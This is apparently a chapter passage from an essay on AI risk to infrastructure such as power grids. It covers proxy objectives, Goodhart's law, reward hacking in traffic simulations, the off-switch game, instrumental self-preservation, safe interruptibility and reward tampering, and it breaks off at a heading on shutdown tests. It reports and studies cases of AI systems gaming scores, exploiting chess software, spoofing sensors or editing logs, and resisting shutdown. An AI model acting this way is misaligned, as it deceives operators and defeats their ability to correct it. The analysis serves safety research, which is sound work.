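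### The argument in five premises

The versions of the concern differ, but for infrastructure one can put them in a common form.

1. Authority: people let AI systems act on infrastructure, or rely on their advice so heavily that nobody checks it.
2. Faulty proxy: some of these systems pursue a measured target that departs from what people want, in a way that harms them.
3. Failed correction: people do not correct the fault in time, either because the system resists or because they fail to notice, cannot agree or have no substitute.
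4. Spread: the failure reaches far beyond the place where it began, through the network or because many places use similar systems.
5. Irrecoverable harm: the damage is so great or so lasting that society cannot recover from it.

If all five conditions hold in the same case, an AI system with no hostile purpose could cause a permanent catastrophe through infrastructure. Wiener describes the faulty proxy and one way correction can fail, which is that people find out too late. Christiano adds the resistance of influence-seeking systems and the cascade. In the second part of his account, the fault may go beyond a bad proxy, because he sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken down and one that has stopped pursuing its proxy. Critch and Russell explain why people might be unable to agree on a shutdown. Gradual disempowerment fits the list least well, because nothing has to spread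 when competition pushes institutions everywhere in the same direction, and because giving AI authority is already much of the harm.

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step in such a sequence does not automatically support the others. For a single route to catastrophe, the probability of the whole is

P = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1 to 3) × P(5 given 1 to 4)

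If each factor were one half, P would be about 3 per cent, though this is only arithmetic, not an estimate. The factors may be higher than they look when taken separately, because one cause can affect several. An operator that automates to save money may dismiss the staff who could have corrected the system, so granting authority also makes correction less likely. There may also be several routes to the same outcome, and blocking one does not block the rest.

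The fifth premise needs the most care because "catastrophe" covers very different outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Severe disruption, even if unprecedented, is none of these if people survive and can rebuild. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why people living in very different circumstances around the world would all fail to adapt, while anyone who argues for permanent disempowerment as the outcome has to explain why nobody could ever take back the authority that people had handed over.

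*Dark Speculation* (2025) lists disrupted air, sea and ground transport and the coordinated failure of power grids among the possible classes of catastrophic AI risk. It adds that the likely distribution of losses in each class is unknown. A grid failure could last a day or a year, and only the year-long blackout would raise serious doubt about whether a society could recover.

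## How a proxy objective comes to work against people

A system can harm people by pursuing a measured target, even if no one acts out of malice. The proxy objective is a formula, and the system searches for whatever raises its value. Whether people suffer depends on how the formula accounts for their needs, and this can go wrong in three ways.

The formula may leave out something people need. A dispatch program with no term for noise will run the generator next to a hospital all night whenever that generator is the cheapest.

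A proxy objective may also penalize a system for meeting people's needs. The heating controller described earlier loses reward for every unit of energy it buys, and only the weight λ on discomfort keeps it from leaving the building cold. Suppose that keeping an office one degree warmer costs 15 cents an hour, and that the designer has set λ at 10 cents an hour for each degree of discomfort. The controller then earns the most reward by not heating at all, because each degree of warming adds 15 cents to the energy bill and takes only 10 cents off the discomfort penalty. Such a penalty gives the system a constant incentive to neglect the need, whereas a need that the formula omits suffers only when something else competes with it.

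Finally, a system may be able to raise its score by denying some people service. A late train can improve its punctuality by skipping a stop, and the punctuality figure does not count the passengers left on the platform. Similarly, a benefits office can shrink its backlog by rejecting claims.

### Choosing whose power to cut

RAND warns that an AI system might divert energy away from older, less efficient homes if that maximised the grid's performance. RAND does not explain how this would happen, but an example with invented numbers shows one way.

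On a freezing night, a grid with 1,000,000 customers is 120 megawatts short for ten hours, so some customers have to lose power. The software that chooses whom to cut off is set to minimise average outage minutes per customer. Old, badly insulated homes with electric heating draw 6 kilowatts each, and typical homes draw 4.

Plan A cuts off the same 20,000 old homes for the whole ten hours, which saves 20,000 × 6 kilowatts, or 120 megawatts. Plan B rotates 90-minute cuts among 200,000 typical homes. About 30,000 of them are without power at any moment, which also saves 120 megawatts. The scores are

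Plan A: 20,000 × 600 minutes ÷ 1,000,000 = 12 minutes

Plan B: 200,000 × 90 minutes ÷ 1,000,000 = 18 minutes

The software picks plan A because cutting off an old house saves 50% more power than cutting off a typical home, but still adds only one customer to the count. It does this even though nothing in the score refers to old houses.

Plan A is also much the more dangerous. An unheated house cools towards the outdoor temperature along a roughly exponential curve. If it is −10°C outside and the house starts at 20°C, a plausible curve for a badly insulated one is

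indoor temperature after t hours = −10 + 30 × e^(−t/15)

This gives about 17°C after 90 minutes and about 5°C after ten hours. A frail person with no other heating can die at 5°C. The average doesn't show this difference, because ten hours without power for one household adds as much to it as one minute each for 600 households.

A different score can change the choice:

| Score to minimise | Plan A | Plan B | Better score | What the score misses |
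|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average outage minutes per customer | 12 | 18 | A | How long any one home goes without heat |
| Share of customers cut off | 2% | 20% | A | How long the cuts last |
| Energy not supplied | 1,200 MWh | 1,200 MWh | Neither | Who goes without it |
| Longest single outage | 600 minutes | 90 minutes | B | Repeated cuts to the same home |
| Average of squared outage minutes | 7,200 | 1,620 | B | Homes where even 90 minutes is dangerous |

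The last two scores favour the safer plan, but each has a gap. If the software minimises the longest single outage, it can cut off the same older homes for 90 minutes, reconnect them for five and cut them off again, all night. Counting each home's total hours without power would prevent this. It would still not protect someone on a home ventilator, for whom a single 90-minute cut may be fatal. The operator could keep a register of such households, but it would miss anyone who had not signed up.

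A fixed limit may work better than a more sophisticated score. If a rule says that no home may go without power for more than two hours in freezing weather, the software cannot trade one household's safety for a shorter average outage elsewhere. The operator still has to decide in advance what happens when a shortage is so severe that no plan satisfies the rule.

If the equipment can only disconnect whole blocks of customers, a program could not single out old houses as precisely as in the example. But old houses often stand next to each other, so the program could still choose blocks with many old houses.

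### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The outage score is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975, and others have since broadened it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

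In the regressional form, anyone who chooses by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The simplest model is

M = G + noise

where M is the measure and G the goal. Take the AI tools that estimate how much power each transmission line can carry. If a dispatch program sends extra power over the lines with the most estimated headroom, it will tend to pick lines whose headroom the tool has overestimated. Suppose that real headroom varies between lines with a variance of 4 and that the tool's errors have a variance of 1, both following a bell curve. A line that seems to have 10 megawatts more headroom than average then has, on average, only 10 × 4/(4 + 1) = 8 megawatts more.

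Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI systems that are part of the world they act on, still treats it as the easiest of the four to handle, because one can estimate the likely error and discount for it. An operator who knew the two variances above could multiply each estimate by 0.8.

The extremal form occurs when optimisation pushes a system into conditions where the measure and the goal are no longer correlated. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can withstand. A controller that runs turbines while the reading is within limits could therefore keep them turning in a storm that destroys them. A relationship that a model has learned from data can fail in the same way. A straight line may describe how demand rises as the weather gets colder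 on ordinary winter days, but not in a deep freeze, when every household turns on an electric heater. RAND raises this type of risk, saying that an AI system might make erratic decisions in an emergency that its training data hardly covered. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply.

In the causal form, acting on the measure changes its relationship to the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds many in one windy area, the windmills slow the wind, and the model no longer applies. The model may have been perfectly accurate before construction, so more data from that period would not have helped.

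In the adversarial form, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A grid operator could create the same problem by paying customers to use less electricity than usual during a shortage. Customers who expected the scheme could run their air conditioning needlessly the week before to make their usual consumption look higher, then collect the payment for switching it off.

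The outage example fits the extremal form best. On an ordinary night, when most cuts are short, fewer outage minutes mean less hardship. This stops being true in a freeze, when a program searches all possible plans for the one with the lowest average outage time.

### When further optimisation does harm

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a mathematical version of it. The paper gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete proxy must eventually leave people worse off.

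Their model describes the world using L attributes that a person cares about, such as the price of electricity or the size of the winter reserve. The person's utility U rises whenever any attribute improves. The attributes share limited resources, expressed as a constraint C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C also rises whenever any attribute improves. Once the resources are fully in use, improving one attribute means giving up some of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that covers only J of the attributes (J < L), and the machine keeps improving the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

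Under the first theorem, if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little further and use the freed resources to improve the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This need not be a disaster, because the minimum might be tolerable. The second theorem identifies when it is not. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall low enough to do serious harm. Under these conditions, fully optimising the proxy brings true utility below any given level, provided that the missing attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete proxy in the model and every method of optimising it.

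Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system that has four attributes. The same formulas can describe an imaginary power company:

U = a + b + c + d, subject to a² + b² + c² + d² ≤ 100

Let a stand for low prices, b for average reliability, c for winter reserve and d for supply to remote homes. The proxy is a + b, and no attribute can fall below zero. In the table, the company improves a and b equally and reduces c and d equally.

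| Stage | a and b, each | c and d, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Some optimisation | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| More | 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Still more | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Maximum proxy | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

A manager who saw only the proxy would see every step as progress. True utility also rises at first, partly because the company had spare resources and partly because it had neglected prices and average reliability. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and then falls. In the last step, the proxy gains about 0.14, while the attributes it leaves out lose 2.

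The fall accelerates because of what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. With these formulas the sensitivity of a is 1/(2a), so each unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility the more of it there already is. When a is 7 and c is 1, a small gain in a reduces c by seven times as much. Many things people want from infrastructure have similar diminishing returns. For example, the tenth hour of heating on a cold day matters less than the first.

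The theorem in its strongest form does not apply to a real grid, because a home cannot receive less than no electricity. But an unmeasured service that competes for resources can still fall to its minimum. This is harmless when a street loses its decorative lighting, but may be fatal when a house loses heat in a freeze. Some improvements, such as trimming trees near power lines, can make supply both cheaper and more reliable for everyone. The theorem assumes that services compete for shared resources, so it does not apply until such improvements run out.

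Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is for people to keep revising the proxy. In the example, people could optimise a and b until all four sensitivities are equal, and then stop.

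Regularly revising the proxy does not help if the machine may waste resources. In the worst case, the machine could destroy a large amount of an unmeasured attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which takes from unmeasured attributes only what it uses for measured ones. They show that people can guarantee continued improvement if they always include the most sensitive attributes in the proxy and the machine changes the world slowly enough for them to react. Combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible state.

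A utility could probably revise the proxy as quickly as the guarantee requires for decisions it reviews every month, such as how much reserve to buy, but not during a fault that lasts ten seconds. The guarantee also assumes that people can see all the attributes and that the machine does not interfere when they change its target. A capable system might have an incentive to interfere.

### The traffic simulation

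Researchers had reported many individual cases of reward hacking, in which a system trained by reinforcement learning exploits a gap in its reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied it more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations, which covered road traffic, insulin doses for a diabetes patient, the Atari game Riverraid, and pandemic policy in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. They trained controllers on each proxy and measured how well the controllers did on the true objective. To see the effect of capability, they made the controllers' neural networks about a hundred to ten thousand times larger.

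The proxies had three types of flaw. Some included the right concerns but weighted them wrongly. Others used a different quantity to measure the same concept, such as average speed instead of travel time. One covered too small an area, as when a city measures speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion into side streets.

In the best-known case, cars on a ramp had to merge onto a highway. Most cars followed a standard model of human driving. A trained controller set the acceleration of the rest, using their position and speed and those of the cars just in front and behind. The true objective was a short average commute with gentle acceleration, but the proxy replaced commute time with average speed. Controllers with small neural networks let their cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Controllers with larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp and kept them there.

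A controller scored on average speed can raise its score by keeping a car stopped on a highway ramp. Suppose that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If it merges and all 21 then travel at 25 metres per second, the average is 25. If it stays on the ramp and the other 20 travel at 30, the average is 600/21, or about 28.6. But the people in the stopped car never arrive, so average travel time grows without limit.

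Pan and colleagues found that larger networks did worse on the true objective for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases the change was abrupt, and controllers above a certain size behaved quite differently from those below it.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Worse for the true objective? | Abrupt change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too little weight on harsh acceleration | No | No |
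| Traffic | Too little weight on lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
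| Insulin | Medical risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Because the changes are abrupt, tests of smaller controllers may not reveal that a larger one will do worse. An engineer who saw steady improvement across a series of ever larger controllers might reasonably expect the next one to be better still. The precision of control also mattered. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic controller choose its acceleration more finely, the proxy score stayed about the same, but performance on the true objective got worse.

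Two of the five bad results are open to dispute. In the pandemic simulation, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because restrictions without visible illness could cause unrest, but some governments might welcome the result. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin. This counted as a failure only because the true objective was a poor patient's expected costs, at $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit. The traffic results are clearer, since hardly anyone would want to wait on a ramp indefinitely.

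A proxy can fail even when it looks like a good one. Pan and colleagues checked whether proxy and true reward rose and fell together over 30 runs, and found that reward hacking occurred even where the two were strongly and positively correlated. The correlation was negative only when average speed replaced commute time in the merging simulation. That case is the most famous, but it is poor evidence that a good-looking proxy can fail, and the other cases support the claim better.

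They also tried to detect bad controllers by comparing them with a trusted one. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad controller as more suspect than a good one, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. All three detectors scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, although one reached 88 per cent on the pandemic simulation.

### What later research adds

Later researchers have reproduced the behaviour on the ramp. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes a controlled car that stops indefinitely while highway traffic speeds past and the cars on the ramp wait. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses versions of the same traffic and pandemic simulations to study countermeasures. The repeated results make the basic finding more credible, but the evidence still comes from closely related simulators. None of these works tests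 a controller on a real road, where drivers stuck on a ramp would soon report the problem.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a theoretical paper, suggests that a very small flaw in a reward can keep a system from ever pursuing its real goal. It analyses a system that can either stay in a useful intermediate state or move on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward M, but the system must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. If a proxy wrongly gives a reward of M/20 for every step in the intermediate state, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there forever. For example, if M is 1,000 and the time in the ordinary state is 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal earns an average of about 1 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 50.

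Grid reserves are a means in this sense, since operators hold them for emergencies. A controller rewarded slightly for every hour its batteries were full might keep them full even during the kind of shortage the operator bought them for. However, the theorem concerns one constructed example, and a different reward for actual emergencies could reverse the result.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that its experiments probably did not capture the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, because models at the time were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy actively. It cautions that its results might not hold for models that can. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, cite experiments in which newer reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were told to win against a chess engine. When the models inferred that they could not win by legal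 moves, they often exploited flaws in the game software to register a win. Similarly, an agent with access to a utility's records could in principle improve an outage score by editing the log instead of restoring power.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study how often optimising a proxy reverses progress. They use the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error, or the gap between them. The result depends largely on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, as people's heights roughly do, Goodhart's law is very weak. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the best-scoring options can be the ones with the largest errors, and among them a higher score goes with a worse result.

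Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are unrelated to the goal. When both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, they show that

expected goal ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

for options that score above a high threshold m. Here a is the variance of the goal, b that of the error and c their covariance, which measures how far they move together. With the variances from the transmission-line example and no covariance, the fraction is 4/5. The goal keeps improving as the threshold rises, although differences in score among the top options tell one less and less about which is really best. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign case.

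In another constructed case, large errors occur mostly where the goal is low, and the goal falls towards its minimum. A storm may produce this combination in infrastructure by knocking out both a district's electricity and the meters that report outages, so that the worst-hit district appears to have none. A program that sent repair crews according to reported outages would then leave that district until last. In such cases, the relationship between errors and harm matters as much as how large the errors can get.

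### Is there a principled limit?

Building on this research, Maier and colleagues argue that training never produces a system that perfectly satisfies its objective, because data, model size and computing time are all finite, and that the objective itself never fully captures what the developer wants. Under strong optimisation, these gaps may grow until further progress on the proxy makes things worse. They consider this a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can tell in advance where that point lies, they call for a principled limit on optimisation, either by stopping training early or by restricting the model's capacity.

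The claim about the default goes further than the proofs behind it. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only specific families of distributions, and infer from these that the outlook worsens as large errors become more common relative to large values of the goal. But in the harmful case Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed, the goal falls faster when extreme errors are rarer. Not knowing how errors are distributed is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the worst distribution is the usual one. In the 2022 simulations, four of the nine flawed proxies did no measurable harm as capability grew, though nine proxies are too few to establish a rate, and more optimisation might have changed the result.

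The claim that nobody can find the breaking point in advance has better support, since the abrupt changes in the traffic simulation would have surprised anyone who extrapolated from smaller networks. But people do not always need to, because they may be able to monitor the true objective and revise the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose. A city can reset a badly timed traffic signal the next day, but revising the proxy comes too late if a decision kills people before anyone has examined the results.

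The proposed remedy, stopping early to leave a safety margin, requires some idea of where the danger begins, which Maier and colleagues say nobody can know. A cap on network size would have prevented the behaviour on the ramp, but Pan and colleagues could identify the right size only because they had the true objective for comparison. A very strict cap would avoid the problem but lose much of the benefit, including any reserves that better building controls might free up on a cold night.

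Limiting optimisation also does little to prevent harm from a crude proxy. The software in the outage example only had to compare two numbers, 12 and 18, to choose the deadlier plan. A rule that no home may lose power for more than two hours in a freeze would exclude that plan however capable the software was.

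## Why a system might resist correction

Most remedies for a bad proxy need a person who can step in, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee relied on the assumption that the system would not interfere with that person. A system could interfere without hostility or a survival instinct. It might disable a switch, learn to avoid situations where people intervene, or distort the readings people use to decide whether to intervene. Fixed optimisers, trained controllers and AI agents differ considerably in which of these they could do.

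### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question to a single decision. A robot can take an action but is uncertain of its value to a human. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling its off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the switch. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the human, who knows whether the action is good or bad.

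Suppose a robot can take an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will allow the good action and block the bad one. The human's decision supplies information that the robot lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never the worse choice, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both outcomes.

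Real operators make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out what deferring is worth when the human sometimes decides wrongly. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, their result comes to

value of acting = p × g − (1 − p) × h

value of deferring = p × (1 − e) × g − (1 − p) × e × h

Here p is the probability that the action is good, g the gain if it is, h the harm if it isn't, and e the human's error rate. Deferring to the human is better than acting when (1 − p) × (1 − e) × h is larger than p × e × g. The first quantity is the harm the human prevents, and the second is the benefit lost when the human blocks a good action.

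| Robot's estimate of the action | Human's error rate | Act | Switch off | Defer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 0% | −2 | 0 | 6 | Defer |
| 60% chance of +10, 40% of −20 | 5% | −2 | 0 | 5.3 | Defer |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% of −20 | 5% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.0 | Defer |
| 99% chance of +10, 1% of −20 | 5% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.4 | Act |
| Certain +10 | 5% | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | Act |

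With these stakes and a 5 per cent error rate, acting becomes a better choice than deferring once the robot's confidence passes about 97.4 per cent. If the possible harm were 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold would be about 99.97 per cent. A robot that gives weight to large harms therefore has a reason to accept oversight even when it is nearly certain it is right.

The last row applies to a system that optimises a fixed proxy. It has no estimate of what people want apart from its score, so it learns nothing from a human decision. If staff would switch it off 5 per cent of the time, its expected score is 9.5 if it defers and 10 if it acts. This is true even if the staff are always right, because the score counts a justified shutdown as the same loss as a mistaken one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to treating the human as a random event, such as lightning.

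The incentive affects behaviour only if a system can also influence the switch and its method of choosing actions takes that influence into account. A dispatch program meets neither condition, because its calculation leaves out its own shutdown. A trained controller could learn to avoid shutdown if its actions affected how often shutdowns happened during training. An AI agent doesn't need this training, because it can read about a planned shutdown.

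Making a machine less certain about what people want would strengthen its incentive to defer to them, but would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident system will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective, and they find that the loss of value grows as the system has more actions to choose from. They also accept that deferring is sometimes wrong, as when a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

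Wängberg and colleagues mention that people may also decide badly because they cannot process information fast enough, as in millisecond trading. During a fast grid fault, a dispatcher might be wrong far more than 5 per cent of the time. A robot built on these principles would then bypass the dispatcher, and might be right to do so. The design therefore works best for slow decisions, as does regular revision of a proxy.

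The model also covers only one decision, in which the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. A grid controller has thousands of meters to learn from. As a robot learns more about people's preferences, it also becomes less uncertain and gradually loses its reason to defer.

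### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is something sought because it helps with many other goals. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is likely to be one for robots, because a robot that no longer works cannot complete its task. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea, arguing that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) points out that the usefulness of these aims does not by itself make a system likely to pursue them. A system may also have goals that count against staying on, such as respect for what people want.

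Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* gives control over one's surroundings as another instrumental goal. An agent told to reduce power cuts would do better if it controlled more breakers, had a larger reserve and was never taken offline for maintenance. Managers might gladly grant the first two, since both would reduce power cuts. An instrumental goal could therefore show up as a series of sensible requests for permission long before anybody tried to switch the agent off.

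Maier and colleagues trace such goals to optimisation. A system that functions longer or becomes more capable has more high-scoring courses of action available to it, whereas a control mechanism removes some. A search for high scores will therefore tend to favour behaviour that resists control. In their view, developers cannot reliably train this tendency out, because an objective that penalised resistance would be as imperfect as any other. Their argument concerns increasingly autonomous general-purpose systems, not fixed optimisers.

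In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the idea a mathematical form. They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep many options open. They call this seeking power, where power means the ability to reach many different outcomes, which a system loses when it shuts down. Suppose, for example, that a system can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and bring about any one of four others. If a reward function ranks the five outcomes in random order, shutdown comes first one time in five, and the best policy is to stay on the other four times.

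Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) extended this work to systems that learn their goals in training. As Thorstad explains, they assume that all reward functions that fit the training equally well are equally likely to be learned. They then consider the system in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. For any reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the values of those two states produces another that fits the training just as well and favours staying on, if the system gives enough weight to the distant future. Each additional state of this kind adds another reward function that favours staying on, so those that favour shutdown become a small minority. Thorstad and other philosophers dispute that training leaves so many reward functions possible.

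These theorems count possible reward functions, but a manufacturer does not pick one at random. An engineer assessing a particular controller can ask whether running scores higher than stopping. Elliott Thornley (2024) proved that, under six assumptions, a system that can influence its off switch will reliably try to prevent a shutdown if it prefers the outcomes of staying on, and will try to cause one if it prefers the outcomes of being off. One of the assumptions is that the system is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the switch.

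The heating controller described earlier shows how a simple change to the reward could turn an incentive to seek shutdown into an incentive to avoid it. The controller's reward consists only of costs and penalties, so it is almost never above zero. If the simulator counted every hour after a shutdown as zero, the controller could raise its total by getting itself switched off. A large enough fixed bonus for every hour of operation would give it a reason to stay on instead. The bonus would not change which heating settings scored best while the controller was running, so a test of the heating alone would not reveal the changed incentive.

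If a preference in either direction causes trouble, one remedy is to train systems to have none. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) did this with reinforcement learning in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game last longer. Their agents became nearly neutral about how long they ran, and still collected almost as many coins as they could in the time they had. Thorstad objects that neutrality means giving up a lot. In one of his examples, a neutral agent chooses at random between a two-step game and a five-step game, no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. Few operators would accept a grid controller that chose at random whether to keep running through a cold night.

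### Learning from interruptions

A controller may keep learning after installation. Staff will sometimes override it, and it also learns from those interruptions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the walk outside, the average reward for outdoor work falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owner wanted it to work outside because that work was more important.

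Similarly, a dispatch controller might learn to avoid conditions that lead a dispatcher to intervene. This would be an improvement if the conditions were dangerous, but harmful if the dispatcher was intervening to protect a district and the controller learned only to prevent the intervention.

Whether this happens depends on the learning algorithm. Two standard ones, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a running estimate of how much reward will follow from each action in each situation. After every step they adjust the estimate towards a target:

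Q-learning: reward received + γ × highest estimate among the next actions

Sarsa: reward received + γ × estimate for the next action actually taken

The factor γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Suppose that the reward just received is 0, that γ is almost 1, and that at the next step the controller can carry on, with an estimated value of 10, or stop, with an estimated value of 2. Staff stop it half the time. The Q-learning target is 10 whether or not they do, because it uses the best available action. The Sarsa target averages 6, because it uses the action the controller actually takes, and half the time that is stopping. A Sarsa controller therefore learns that this path yields low rewards and tends to avoid it.

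Orseau and Armstrong prove that interruptions do not bias Q-learning in the long run, and say that a simple change gives Sarsa the same property. Their method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the controller's own behaviour rather than as an event in its environment. They also show that even an ideal learner that no computer could run could be made safely interruptible in deterministic environments. A system can therefore be good at earning reward without resisting interruption.

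The proof's conditions are hard to meet on a working grid. The controller must keep trying every action in every situation. It must also be able to get from any situation to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes, such as destroying a transformer. Early in training, pressing the red button must sometimes have no effect, so that the controller can explore. An engineer could arrange this in a simulator but not in a control room. The proof also concerns a learner that stores a separate estimate for every situation and action, whereas many current controllers use neural networks.

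A safely interruptible controller does not learn from being overruled, even if its reward is wrong. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward, and they want the controller to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. A dispatcher could restore power to the same valley on ten successive evenings, and the controller would still cut it off on the eleventh. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a press of the switch is evidence that the action was bad. Both approaches can keep a system from resisting its operators, but with safe interruptibility somebody still has to find and fix the fault in the reward.

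### Control over the measurements

An off switch is useful only if operators know when to press it. They often learn this from the same measurements that determine the system's score. In reward tampering, a system changes these measurements instead of what they are supposed to measure.

In the heating controller example, energy costs 15 cents for each degree of warming. If the designer raises the penalty for discomfort from 10 cents a degree to 20, heating the office becomes worthwhile, with a gain of 5 cents a degree. But if the controller can also raise the temperature reading by a degree by blowing a little warm air past the sensor for 1 cent, it gains 19 cents. The higher penalty corrects the original fault but also increases the gain from tampering, which was 9 cents before. The building manager sees a comfortable temperature on the screen and has no reason to intervene. A second sensor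 that the controller cannot affect would show that the office is still cold.

A controller could find this trick by trial and error, without understanding the sensor. An agent with access to records might edit them, as in the earlier outage log example. A fixed optimiser does neither unless someone has made the sensor one of the things it can change.

Bengio describes a more worrying stage, which he calls wireheading. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain until it stops eating. Once a capable system controls its reward, keeping that control may raise its score more than doing what people asked. Repairing the sensor would then threaten its score as much as switching the system off. Bengio compares this to companies that lobby for laws that let them earn more without providing more to society. The comparison is imperfect because companies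 have human managers who plan the lobbying.

Evidence that AI systems resist correction comes from a few experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) identifies two independent studies that found reward hacking. The behaviour spread from simply gaming a target to tampering directly with the reward, and standard countermeasures did not remove it. But it was rare, and nobody has confirmed that it arises under natural conditions.

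A system can also improve its score by changing which people it serves. Suppose a bus company lets software redesign its routes to raise passengers' average rating. Of 1,000 passengers, 800 live in town and give 5 out of 5, and 200 live in villages and give 2, so the average is 4.4. If the software cuts the village routes, the 200 stop travelling and stop answering the survey. The average rises to 5, and the survey no longer includes the people with the strongest reason to demand a correction.

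Maier and colleagues call the general phenomenon performativity, meaning that a model influences the data it learns from or has to predict. Their example is a recommendation system that changes what its users like. They expect the effect to grow as AI systems gain influence, but consider the mathematical results too preliminary to build on.

Even a forecasting model can affect the data used to correct it. Suppose it predicts demand of 1,050 megawatts for a cold evening when the grid can supply only 1,000. The operator asks customers to save electricity, and demand comes to 980. If the company then retrains the model on that figure without recording the appeal, the model learns to predict demand within the grid's capacity on such evenings, and the next forecast gives no warning. This can happen without the model trying to influence anyone. But a company that runs several models and keeps the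 one with the best score may unknowingly select one whose effects on people improve that score.

### Shutdown tests with language models

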